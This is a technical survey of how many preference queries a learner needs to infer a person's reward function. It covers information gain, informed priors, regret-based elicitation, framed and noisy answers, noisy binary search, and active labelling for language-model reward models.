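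Ten people also answered 150 queries about simulated driving and throwing a ball at baskets. About 70 queries were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for throwing. Most people had similar driving preferences, but one preferred collisions to leaving the road and another regarded some collisions as acceptable near misses. After the same number of queries, the estimated weights for these two people remained less certain than those for the others.

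### Identical options and easy questions

Volume removal has a serious flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, identified. If the robot expects the two answers with probabilities a and b, the version of the rule they study gives the query a score of

1 − (a² + b²).

The score is highest when both answers are equally likely. A comparison between two identical trajectories meets this condition, since the person can only pick at random. Either answer halves the probability of every possible set of weights, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 restores them all, so the robot learns nothing from a query with the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the rule had worked in practice because the software searching for the highest-scoring query usually stopped at a more useful one.

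Nearly identical options are also a problem. If a robot believes a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal may offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The query divides the range in half, but few people could tell the two speeds apart.

Their alternative is to choose the query with the highest expected information gain, measured in bits. This is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that a person who knows their own weights would have about it. Suppose the robot assigns half its probability to weights that favour A by some amount of reward and half to weights that favour B by the same amount. If answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two rules give these scores.

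| Difference in reward | Volume-removal score | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 1 |

Volume removal scores these queries equally, but one query with a difference of 3 provides more information than four with a difference of 1. The information gain formula gives easy questions higher scores without a separate measure of difficulty. If people answered without error, the formula's second term would always be zero, and information gain would also be highest for the most even split.

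Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 random users on each of four tasks. On every task, the robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. They then gave 15 people simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people a task with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information-gain queries easier to answer on all three tasks. They also preferred the driving and throwing that the robot had learned from those queries. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) later used information gain instead of volume removal to choose batches.

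The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking queries. Bıyık and colleagues assign each query a penalty in bits and have the robot stop when no query's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. Their proof that this rule is optimal relies on later queries adding less information on average, but it treats those queries as if the robot had fixed them in advance. An adaptive robot might do better by asking a high-penalty query whose answer shows which low-penalty query to ask next.

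Volume removal and information gain both average over the robot's prior, and neither limits the number of queries a particular person may have to answer. Both also depend on a model of how people choose between options, and Bıyık and colleagues list its accuracy as a limitation of their method.

### A prior that separates known from neglected features

Robots often get their prior from demonstrations, and people giving demonstrations pay more attention to some features than to others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug may take care around the laptop but neglect the distance to a person nearby. If the robot treats every part of the demonstration as deliberate, its prior can concentrate on the wrong weight for that distance. Its first few queries then go towards correcting it.

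Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, change the prior before the first query. They sort the features into three groups and treat each differently:

- **Well-taught features** keep the weights that the demonstrations suggest.
- **Neglected features** get a flat prior, so only the queries determine their weights.
- **Irrelevant features** get a prior concentrated around a weight of zero.

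An earlier method of theirs detects neglected features by how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. To find irrelevant features, they describe the task to a language model, ask it ten times whether each feature matters, and take the majority answer. They still choose queries by information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so this rule selects trajectories that differ on them.

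They tested this informed prior in two simulations, in which a robot arm carried a utensil or a cup past obstacles. Each had four relevant features, four irrelevant ones and ten initial demonstrations. The simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 cases across the two simulations. The standard method formed its prior from the demonstrations without correction. After five queries, the trajectories judged best with the informed prior had a reward 13.0 per cent higher than those judged best with the standard method. After ten queries, the difference was 11.3 per cent. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after four queries in a case with two neglected features. These figures compare performance after the same number of queries, so they do not directly show how many queries the prior saved.

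Concentrating the prior on zero for the irrelevant features produced only part of the gain. Merker and colleagues attribute much of the rest to discarding the misleading weights for the neglected features. This made the robot's prior less concentrated for those features, so it learned faster. Similarly, the assistant with eight reward functions did better with a flat prior than with a badly wrong one.

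The method can also mislabel a well-taught feature as neglected. If it does, it resets the feature's expected weight to zero and discards what it learned from the demonstrations. The robot then starts with worse trajectories, and the person has to answer queries about something they have already shown it.

Merker and colleagues also tried having the robot tell people, before the queries, which feature it was uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. The robot then assumed that the answers depended only on that feature. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose quickly and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. The same assumption would prevent these queries from correcting the robot if it had labelled a relevant feature irrelevant.

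In a user study, 12 participants each answered ten queries for each of two tasks under four conditions: with neither the informed prior nor the explanation, with each alone, and with both. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and worked best together. The explanation also reduced reported workload by about seven points on a 100-point scale, but the prior had no effect on workload. Some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature, and one was unsure how much to prioritize it over the others.

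The study does not show how errors in sorting the features would affect the method, because the researchers gave the robot the correct groups. They also told participants the robot's objectives, to have a known answer to compare with the learned reward. People teaching a robot their own preferences may be less consistent.

### Choosing a route without finding the weights

The robot may not need precise weights to choose a good trajectory. For example, the mug-carrying robot might have three routes, each scored from 0 to 1 on how well it avoids the laptop and the person. One route scores 1 for the laptop and 0 for the person, another scores 0 and 1, and a middle route scores 0.8 for both. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the middle route is best for every angle between about 14 and 76 degrees. The table shows how many queries the robot needs for different goals, using the earlier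 nine-degree band as the concentrated prior and the best plan for each column.

| Goal | Most queries | Average, flat prior | Average, concentrated prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the angle to within one degree | 7 | 6.58 | About 4.0 |
| Be certain of the best route | 2 | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Choose a route with a regret of at most 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two queries, one at each dividing angle, are enough to identify the best route with certainty. The concentrated prior slightly raises the average number of queries, because the middle route is now more likely to be best and confirming it takes both queries. If a regret of 0.2 is acceptable, the robot can choose the middle route without asking anything. Someone who cares only about the laptop or only about the person would lose the most, getting 0.8 instead of 1.

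A robot that relies on a prior would also consider how likely such people are. Under the flat prior, the average regret of choosing the middle route without asking is about 0.03, and under the concentrated prior it is about 0.003. If each query carries even a small penalty, the robot with the concentrated prior should probably ask nothing. The maximum regret is 0.2 under either prior.

A single query can also be useful under one approach but not the other. Asking whether the angle is above 14 degrees halves the average regret under the flat prior, but it doesn't lower the greatest possible regret, because after a "yes" the person might still care only about their own distance from the mug. No other single query lowers the greatest possible regret either, although two queries together reduce it to zero. A robot that judged each query separately by whether it lowered the greatest possible regret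 would therefore have no reason to ask the first.

### Minimising the greatest possible regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this approach to decisions that unfold over time. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy chooses an action for each state. The learner knows these probabilities but has only an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state. It evaluates a policy in three steps:

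1. For each reward function within the limits, calculate how much value the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward function.
2. Take the largest of these losses as the policy's greatest possible regret.
3. Choose the policy for which this figure is smallest.

This calculation uses no prior. If the maximum regret is δ, no other policy can be better by more than δ under any reward function within the limits.

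In each query, the learner asks whether the reward of one action in one state is at least b, a value halfway between the limits. This may be hard to answer numerically, but Regan and Boutilier note that the learner can turn it into a choice between two outcomes, one of them a gamble. They also suggest comparing trajectories as a possible extension.

One way to choose a query is to halve the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier instead propose multiplying each interval's width by how often the learner's current policy visits that state and takes that action. The learner does the same for the rival policy that would outperform its own by the most, then asks about the state-action pair with the largest product under either policy. It therefore doesn't ask about a reward that affects neither policy, however uncertain that reward is.

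They tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The rule based on the two policies reached zero regret in fewer than 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. By then the total width of the intervals was still 67.8 per cent of its starting value. The rule that halves the widest interval reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly. The rule based on the two policies selected no queries about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones.

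The larger example divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 queries, which covered only 106.5 of the combinations on average. A server's benefit was known never to fall as it received more resources, so an answer about one combination could also narrow the range of possible rewards for others.

On the random problems, the learner found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 queries but needed more to prove that the policy was near-optimal. A reliable prior could justify stopping earlier, as in the circular pool. The guarantee limits the loss but not the number of queries. Regan and Boutilier report average query counts, so an unlucky user could still face a longer session.

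### When questions cannot improve the guarantee

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) applies worst-case methods to comparisons between options with several attributes. Its example is a Los Angeles homelessness agency choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing. The policies differ in fairness, efficiency and how easy they are to interpret. Officials can choose between two policies, but they would find it very hard to describe their full preferences. The method uses about ten comparisons, which is typical for such surveys, and can select them all in advance or adapt each one to the earlier answers.

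Vayanos and colleagues study two standards for the final recommendation, minimising the greatest possible regret and maximising the lowest possible reward. For the second, they prove that no number of queries improves the guaranteed reward if the learner can recommend any blend of the available options.

A small example shows why. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second, and another option scores the reverse. The person's weights for the attributes are non-negative and add up to 1. If the learner has to recommend one of the two options, it can guarantee only 0 before asking anything, since the person might care only about the other attribute. Asking which option the person prefers raises the guarantee to 0.5. But if the learner can recommend an equal blend, it can guarantee 0.5 without asking. Someone with equal weights gets 0.5 from every blend, so no truthful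 answer from that person would let the learner guarantee more.

The same query is valuable if the standard is regret. Before any questions, the equal blend could be 0.5 worse than the best option. Once the person says which option they prefer, the learner can recommend it with no regret. The lowest possible reward is still 0.5, because someone with equal weights gets that from any recommendation, but this person has no regret because every option gives them the same reward. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, using regret also led to more informative queries than maximising the lowest possible value.

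As with restrictions on rankings, the guarantee does not cover a person whose true weights lie outside the initial limits. A mistaken answer can also exclude the true weights. Vayanos and colleagues therefore keep weights that slightly contradict the answers, as long as the contradictions across all queries add up to no more than a fixed total. A larger total protects against more mistakes, but each answer rules out fewer weights.

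## Framed questions and unreliable answers

Most of the plans so far rely on truthful answers. Suppose the travel assistant asks whether a user prefers a train or a flight, and the user picks the wrong one by accident 10 per cent of the time. The assistant can ask again. If the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time.

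Suppose the assistant always shows the flight first, and the user always picks the first option. The assistant then learns no more from a hundred answers than from one. The order of the options is a frame, a feature of how a question is asked that can change the answer but not the true preference. Wording and default options are also frames. A frame shifts the answer in the same direction every time, so the learner has to vary the frame or ask a different question.

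### Recovering a ranking from framed choices

The economists Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, analyse what a learner can find out by observing people under different frames. Their learner is a regulator looking for a nudge, a frame that helps people choose well without restricting their options. The model has three parts:

- R, the person's true ranking of the alternatives;
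- f, the frame;
- d(R, f), the ranking that the person's choices follow under that frame.

The learner knows the rule d but not the person's true ranking R. For each observation, it picks a frame f and sees the whole ranking d(R, f). Benkert and Netzer assume that every true ranking has at least one frame that leaves it undistorted, though the learner may not know which. A ranking R is identifiable if, for every other ranking R′, some frame f makes d(R, f) differ from d(R′, f). Benkert and Netzer prove that the learner can eventually find the best frame for a person if and only if that person's ranking is identifiable.

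Two ways of choosing among trips a, b, c and d show the difference. In both, the user's true ranking is c, a, b, d.

The first user is content with either of their two best trips, a and c, and takes whichever appears first. When the trips are listed alphabetically, they take a over c, so their choices follow the ranking a, c, b, d. Someone whose true ranking is a, c, b, d makes those same choices whatever the order, so a learner given only alphabetical lists cannot distinguish the two users, however many choices it observes.

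The second user searches a website with two trips on each page, and looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available. When a and b are on the first page, the choices show that the user prefers a to b and c to d, which leaves six of the 24 rankings. When a and d are on the first page, the choices show that the user prefers a to d and c to b. Together, the two observations leave four rankings, all with a and c as the best two trips. This is enough to determine which trips to put on the first page, but not which of the two the user likes better. A third observation with a and c on the same page would complete the ranking.

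For this second model, Benkert and Netzer prove that two observations are enough to find the best first page, however many alternatives there are, unless the page holds exactly half of them and that half is an odd number, in which case three are necessary. Each observation is a ranking, so it takes several pairwise queries. With four trips, each observation takes two queries, one for each page.

Other identifiable models can require far more observations, up to m! − 1 for m alternatives in the worst case. This limit is 23 for four alternatives and 3,628,799 for ten. Benkert and Netzer construct a model that reaches it, in which each frame reveals only whether one particular ranking is the true one. In that model with four alternatives, the average is 12.5 observations if all rankings are equally likely. A prior that puts 0.9 on one ranking and spreads the rest evenly lowers the average to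 2.2, but the maximum is still 23. The counts come from the working paper. The abstract of the journal version, Benkert and Netzer (2018), covers only whether choices contain the necessary information.

All these results assume that the learner knows how frames affect people. Suppose a user understands one of two wordings but misunderstands the other and answers with the opposite of their preference. If the learner knows which wording the user misunderstands, a single query reveals the preference. If it doesn't, a user who answers "train" under the first wording and "flight" under the second could prefer either, and repeating the two questions will never reveal which. But Benkert and Netzer show that if a model makes every ranking identifiable, the rankings remain identifiable when the learner also allows for the possibility that frames do not affect the person at all.

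### Travellers who always pick the first option

Suppose 30 per cent of travellers always pick the option shown first, and the other 70 per cent always answer truthfully. Of the truthful travellers, 60 per cent prefer the train.

A traveller who picks the second option cannot be an order-follower, so one query reveals their preference. If a traveller picks the first option, the assistant asks again with the order reversed. A truthful traveller picks the same trip both times. If the assistant chooses the initial order at random, truthful travellers answer 1.5 queries on average and two at most. With a prior that 90 per cent of truthful travellers prefer the train, the assistant can show the train second in the first query and reduce their average to 1.1.

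An order-follower picks the train once and the flight once. Further queries of this kind produce the same pattern whichever trip they prefer, so the worst-case query complexity is infinite. The expected query complexity is also infinite, because the average includes these travellers. Reducing their share from 30 per cent to 0.01 per cent changes neither result. Both numbers are finite only under a prior that gives order-followers zero probability, which assumes that no such travellers exist.

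The assistant can stop after two queries and guess. If order-followers make up 1 per cent of travellers and 60 per cent of them prefer the train, guessing "train" for all of them is wrong for only 0.4 per cent of travellers, but it is always wrong for order-followers who prefer the flight. Guessing at random does not help much, because any rule fails at least half the time for either the order-followers who prefer the train or those who prefer the flight. No plan of this kind can therefore give every traveller a 95 per cent chance of a correct result.

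Learning about a whole population is easier. Goldin and Reck, whose method Benkert and Netzer describe, estimate preferences from people who choose against the frame. Suppose each traveller answers one query. When the flight comes first, 42 per cent pick the train, and when the train comes first, 28 per cent pick the flight. Truthful travellers therefore make up 70 per cent of the population, and 42/70, or 60 per cent, of them prefer the train. Extending this figure to the other 30 per cent, who follow the order, requires assuming that they have similar preferences. Without that assumption, the share of all travellers who prefer the train could be anywhere from 42 to 72 per cent.

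A developer who randomises the order and ignores the difference gets an average of 57 per cent for the train. The majority is right, but the estimated difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 0.41 to 0.28. Random order stops the frame from favouring either option but makes preferences look weaker than they are.

### Questions that reveal more

Benkert and Netzer note that the problem is straightforward when there is a neutral frame, such as a form with no default. Order is harder to remove because every list has a first item. An open question such as "How would you like to travel?" avoids listing the options, and a record of past bookings might also help if the traveller did not simply book the first result.

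If the order of the options influences a traveller's choice without fully determining it, the assistant can measure that influence. Suppose a traveller values the train $6 more than the flight but takes the second option only if it is better by more than $20. The assistant offers a discount on whichever trip comes second. The traveller switches to the train at a discount of $14 and to the flight at $26. Half the difference between the two discounts is the preference for the train, $6, and their average is the advantage of being listed first, $20. If both discounts lie between $0 and $80, the assistant can use repeated halving to place each in a $5 interval with four queries. After eight queries, it knows that the traveller values the train $5 to $10 more than the flight. This method assumes that being listed first gives both trips the same advantage. It also fails if the traveller ignores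 the trips' features, because no discount would then change the choice.

The choice of decision problem also matters when answers are truthful. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a learner that watches people's decisions instead of asking questions. Their running example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of a heart attack is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. In general, if correct decisions do no harm, this threshold, c, is the harm from an unnecessary treatment divided by the sum of the harms from the two errors.

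If every patient's test is conclusive, all doctors treat the same patients, and the learner cannot infer c from their decisions. The learner needs cases where the facts are uncertain, because doctors with different thresholds then act differently. This is consistent with Bıyık and colleagues' finding that easy questions work better, because their questions are easy for each person to answer, but people with different preferences answer them differently.

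Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to find c to within ε grows in proportion to 1/(p_c × ε), where p_c is the density of cases with risks near c. A short argument shows why. The learner needs to see one untreated patient with a risk just below c and one treated patient with a risk just above it. The chance that m random cases include no patient within ε on a given side is at most about e^(−m × p_c × ε), so

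m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

cases are enough for a failure chance of δ. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, finding c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 74 decisions. If only a tenth as many cases lie near the threshold, it takes about 740. A learner that could choose the cases would need four, by repeated halving. Laidlaw and Russell warn, however, that people may judge a described case differently from one they experience, which makes the description itself a possible frame.

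They also show that uncertain cases can reveal the preferences of people who decide imperfectly. A doctor who ignores one test may still treat every patient whose risk, judged from the remaining information, exceeds c. If the learner knows what the doctor ignores, it can recalculate the risks and find c as before. If it knows only which omissions are possible, it can still recover c under an additional smoothness condition.

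### The cost of random error

Random error makes each answer less informative by an amount that the learner can calculate. Suppose every answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The learner's uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is at most one bit, and the part due to noise is the entropy

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)).

If an answer is wrong with probability p, it provides at most I(p) = 1 − H(p) bits about the preference, where H is the binary entropy function. This is the capacity of a channel that flips each bit with probability p. Learning each bit therefore takes at least 1/I(p) answers on average.

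| Chance of a wrong answer | Bits per answer | Answers per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

Identifying one of eight equally likely reward functions takes three bits of information, so near-certainty requires at least about 5.6 answers on average at 10 per cent error and 15.9 at 25 per cent. Under the concentrated prior from the second section, which has an entropy of 1.98 bits, these minimums fall to 3.7 and 10.5. The prior lowers the minimum by the same proportion at every error rate, but the reduction grows from about one answer when there are no errors to more than five at 25 per cent error.

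### Stopping when one answer leads

The learner also has to decide how many times to repeat a query. It can fix the number in advance or stop once one option leads by enough answers. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the option it names by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Starting from even odds, a lead of two answers gives odds of 81 to 1, so a learner that stops there is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time. If 25 per cent of answers are wrong, each answer multiplies the odds by 3, and the same confidence requires a lead of four.

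| Chance of a wrong answer | Lead required | Average number of answers | Fixed number for similar accuracy | Chance of exceeding the fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2.4 | 5 | 3.2% |
| 25% | 4 | 7.8 | 17 | 4.7% |

Sequential stopping takes less than half as many questions on average as a fixed plan, because most sessions start with a run of consistent answers and stop early, whereas a fixed plan makes everyone answer enough questions to cover the unlucky sessions. But sequential stopping has no maximum, since the two answers could keep returning to a tie. A cap sets a maximum with only a small increase in failures. With a 10 per cent error rate, stopping after at most six answers and tossing a coin if they are tied raises the failure rate from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent.

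A concentrated prior shortens sessions further. If 90 per cent of users prefer the train, the prior odds are 9 to 1, which is as much evidence as one answer with a 10 per cent error rate. The assistant can therefore stop once the train leads by one answer or the flight leads by three. The average number of answers needed falls from 2.4 to 1.4, and the overall failure rate stays at 1.2 per cent.

However, the failures now fall mainly on the minority who prefer the flight. These users answer 3.2 queries on average, and the assistant still wrongly concludes "train" 11 per cent of the time, compared with a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent for users who prefer the train. When answers are noisy, even a correct prior can therefore mean lower accuracy as well as more questions for an unusual user. An assistant that guarantees every user the same accuracy has to give up this saving.

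### Binary search with noisy answers

Repeating each step of a binary search until it is almost certain wastes answers, because a doubtful early answer often becomes clear from later ones. Ben Or and Hassidim (2008), in *The Bayesian learner is optimal for noisy binary search*, instead keep a probability for every position on the scale:

1. Query near the median of these probabilities.
2. Raise the probabilities on the side the answer favours, lower the others, and rescale them to add up to 1.
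3. When one position has become likely enough, search the positions around it more closely.

*Twenty Questions with Noise* reports a later proof that querying the median is optimal when both answers are equally prone to error.

For n positions, Ben Or and Hassidim give an expected query count of log2 n / I(p), plus smaller terms that grow with log log n. They first place the list and its mirror image on a circle and rotate the circle by a random amount, so that to the learner the target is equally likely to be anywhere. An average calculated for a flat prior therefore holds for every target, and no target needs more queries on average than any other.

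That result holds for the hardest target, but it doesn't limit how long a single session can run. Ben Or and Hassidim show that the chance that the number of queries in a session exceeds log2 n / I(p) by more than k times a fixed multiple of log log n / I(p) is at most 1/k. This limit is weak because it allows one session in ten to overrun by more than ten times that multiple.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found two problems in these proofs. One step divides the total information needed by the average gain per query, which is not valid without further argument. A more serious error is that the proof treats the answers in one stretch of the list as independent, although the learner decided where to query based on earlier answers. They give a new algorithm with two stopping rules, one for each measure:

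- If the learner stops when it is confident enough, the average under a flat prior is at most (log2 n + log2(1/δ) + 3) / I(p), where δ is the permitted chance of failure.
- If it stops after a number of queries fixed in advance, that number is log2 n / I(p) plus terms that grow with √(log n × log(1/δ)) and log(1/δ), also divided by I(p).

For long lists, the two measures therefore differ little relative to their size. Their leading terms are identical, and the number of extra queries needed to guarantee a maximum query count grows only with the square root of log n. Dereniowski and colleagues know of no proof that these extra queries are necessary.

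With a million positions, 10 per cent error and δ = 1 per cent, the first formula gives about 56 queries. Halving takes 20 queries when every answer is correct. To reach the same overall confidence by repeating each of those 20 steps a fixed number of times would take 11 answers per step, or 220 in total.

A learner can also lower its average number of queries without becoming more efficient. Dereniowski and colleagues describe a technique from Ben Or and Hassidim that multiplies the expected number of queries by roughly 1 − δ. A learner that may fail in 5 per cent of sessions can guess immediately in almost 5 per cent of them, which lowers the average by nearly 5 per cent, but nobody who completes a normal session answers fewer questions. Ben Or and Hassidim's lower bound on the average, (1 − δ)(log2 n − 10) / I(p), accounts for this technique, but it is zero for a list of 1,024 positions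 and so is uninformative for short lists.

In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), Gu and Xu sharpened the lower bound by counting the queries that confirm the result. To be sure of a position, the learner has to rule out the positions on both sides, just as confirming a medium budget took two threshold questions. For small δ, comparing the target with its two neighbours takes at least about

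2 × log2(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) × log2((1 − p)/p))

queries on average. With δ = 1 per cent this is about five at 10 per cent error and 17 at 25 per cent. A prior that points to the right position can shorten the search, but a learner that guarantees the same accuracy for every target still has to make these checks.

A constant error rate is a simplification. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors become more common as the options get closer in reward, so answers to the queries nearest the target are the least reliable. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* covers a more general case, in which the probability of a given answer only has to rise along the scale. The number of queries is again log2 n divided by a constant, plus smaller terms, but the constant depends on how sharply that probability changes near the target.

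### Telling error, order and disagreement apart

Developers can see when labels disagree in preference data for language models, but they can't see why. If two annotators have the same preference and each errs independently with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 18 per cent when p is 10 per cent and 37.5 per cent when p is 25 per cent. Annotators may also disagree because they want different things or because they saw the responses in different orders. Repeating some comparisons under controlled conditions can separate these causes.

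| Who answers again | Order of the options | Possible causes of a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same annotator | Same | Random error |
| The same annotator | Reversed | Random error, order |
| Another annotator | Same | Random error, different preferences |
| Another annotator | Reversed | All three |

Repeated comparisons have to be far enough apart that annotators do not remember their earlier answers. If the true disagreement rate is 18 per cent, the rate measured from 400 repeated comparisons will usually be within four percentage points of it.

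A shared frame can produce high agreement, so high agreement does not show that labels are reliable. In the earlier example, two truthful travellers agree 52 per cent of the time. If order-followers make up 30 per cent of the population, two random travellers agree 60 per cent of the time when both see the train first, but only 46 per cent when they see opposite orders.

Instructions are harder to check, because all annotators on a project usually receive the same ones. If the wording leads them to favour longer responses, it shifts every row of the table in the same way, so the repeats won't reveal it. To detect this, the developer would have to assign different wordings to annotators at random. Even then, a difference between the groups shows only that the wording matters, and the developer needs other evidence to decide which group's answers are closer to what people want.

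## Guarantees on labels for language-model reward models

A developer collecting preference data for a language model usually starts with a pool of prompts, each with two responses. To study how many labels the developer needs, researchers describe each pair of responses by a list z of d numbers, the differences between the two responses' features. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, suggest taking the features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. As with the robot's trajectories, the reward difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, z·θ, where θ is the list of unknown weights. Annotators answer according to the Bradley-Terry model.

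The learner chooses each pair based on the labels so far. Researchers prove three kinds of guarantee about such a learner:

- A **worst-case guarantee** holds for every reward function within stated limits. It depends only on those limits, the number of features and the accuracy required.
- An **instance-dependent bound** varies with the true reward function and the available pairs, so it is lower for easy problems.
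- An **average over a prior** gives the expected number of labels when the true reward function is a random draw from that prior.

Because labels are noisy, worst-case and instance-dependent guarantees usually allow a small chance δ of failure.

### Labelling the most uncertain pair

Das and colleagues' method, active preference optimization, fits the weights to the labels collected so far and calculates how uncertain each pair's reward difference still is. This uncertainty is

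b(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where H is a matrix that grows with each label. A label on one pair therefore reduces the uncertainty about every pair with similar features. The learner always labels the pair with the largest b. An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues chose one response this way and drew the other at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response almost always loses, so the label reveals little.

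They measure error by the regret on the worst prompt, which is the most reward anyone loses if the learned model picks the response. With T labels, this regret is at most of order d × √(κ/T), leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. The factor κ reflects how little a label reveals when one response is much better than the other. If R is the largest possible reward difference, then

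κ = 2 + e^R + e^−R.

The number of labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to κ, which is about 5 for R = 1, 22 for R = 3, 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10.

Most developers draw prompts at random, and Das and colleagues construct a case in which this fails. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts and a budget of 100 labels. For 9,999 prompts the feature differences are (1, 0), and for one unusual prompt they are (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights make the first response better by 9.2 on every prompt, so annotators prefer it 99.99 per cent of the time. With probability at least 98 per cent, a random sample misses the unusual prompt and every label favours the first response. The best fit to those labels puts all the weight on the first feature, so it ranks the responses to the unusual prompt in the wrong order, for a regret of 9.2.

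The uncertainty rule selects the unusual prompt by its second query, because labels on the ordinary prompts leave the second feature's weight unknown. With one label on an ordinary prompt and one on the unusual prompt, both favouring the better response, the best fit equals the true weights.

This failure is large only if we judge the learner by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the random sample's regret is only 0.0009, which is negligible if the unusual prompt is a request for a limerick, but perhaps not if it describes a medical emergency.

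Das and colleagues also ran two experiments with a version that selects pairs in batches. In the first, the small language model GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. A reward model trained on 5 per cent of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by uncertainty, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 per cent. The second experiment used dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. A language model trained with 2,000 chosen labels beat one trained with 2,000 random labels in 60 per cent of comparisons. The pool in this experiment was designed to favour careful selection, with more than half of its 8,000 pairs being near-ties with a reward difference between −1 and 1.

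### Asking only when plausible reward functions disagree

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) studies a learner that acts for T rounds and decides in each round whether to ask a person to compare two trajectories. It produces one trajectory from its latest policy and the other from the previous policy. It then samples pairs of reward functions from its current beliefs and calculates how much the functions in each pair disagree, on average, about which trajectory is better and by how much. It asks the person only if this average disagreement exceeds a threshold ε.

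They analyse two versions. The version without a prior covers rewards that are linear in d features. With high probability, its number of queries is at most of order

d⁴ × (κ + B²)² / ε²,

where B limits the size of the weights. The Bayesian version draws the reward function and the environment from a known prior and bounds the expected number of queries. One form of this bound is κ² × C / ε², where C measures the complexity of the set of candidate reward functions.

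In both versions, a lower threshold means more queries and less regret. If ε = T^−β for some β between 0 and 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of queries as T^(2β). The following figures are for a million rounds and leave out all other factors.

| β | Queries | Total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
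| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no method can improve on this trade-off for every reward function. This bound is for the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a much lower average under a favourable prior.

Wu and Sun's Bayesian bound cannot show such a saving because it depends on which candidates the prior allows, not on their probabilities. With 1,024 candidate reward functions, the bound is the same for a flat prior, which has 10 bits of entropy, as for a prior that gives one candidate a probability of 0.99 and has only 0.18 bits. For linear rewards, C is roughly proportional to d², so the Bayesian bound grows more slowly with d than the bound without a prior. This is weak evidence that the prior helps, since the two methods differ and Wu and Sun say their dependence on d may be loose.

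The Bayesian method can use far fewer labels than its bound. Under the confident prior, two random draws are the same candidate at least 98 per cent of the time. If every trajectory's reward lies between 0 and 1, two candidates can disagree by at most 2 about a difference in reward, so the average disagreement is below 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, the learner never requests a label. One person in 100 has a different reward function, and in 99 per cent of rounds this person gets behaviour designed for the majority. Without labels, this never improves. The expected regret stays low because such people are rare. The guarantee without a prior rules this out because it must hold for each person's reward function.

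### Dividing the uncertainty by the reward difference

Das and colleagues' rule reduces uncertainty wherever it is largest. Zhao and Jun, who aim to predict which response people prefer in every pair, point out that this can waste labels, because a rough estimate is enough if the whole range of plausible values lies on one side of zero. Three pairs with the following estimates illustrate this.

| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Margin of error | Margin minus estimate |
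|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Das and colleagues' rule would label pair A, which has the widest margin of error, although its reward difference is almost certainly positive. Uncertainty sampling, an older rule that picks the pair whose estimated reward difference is closest to zero, would label pair C. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimate from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result, which is B. A negative result means that the margin of error is too small to change the estimate's sign, so the learner doesn't need a label for that pair.

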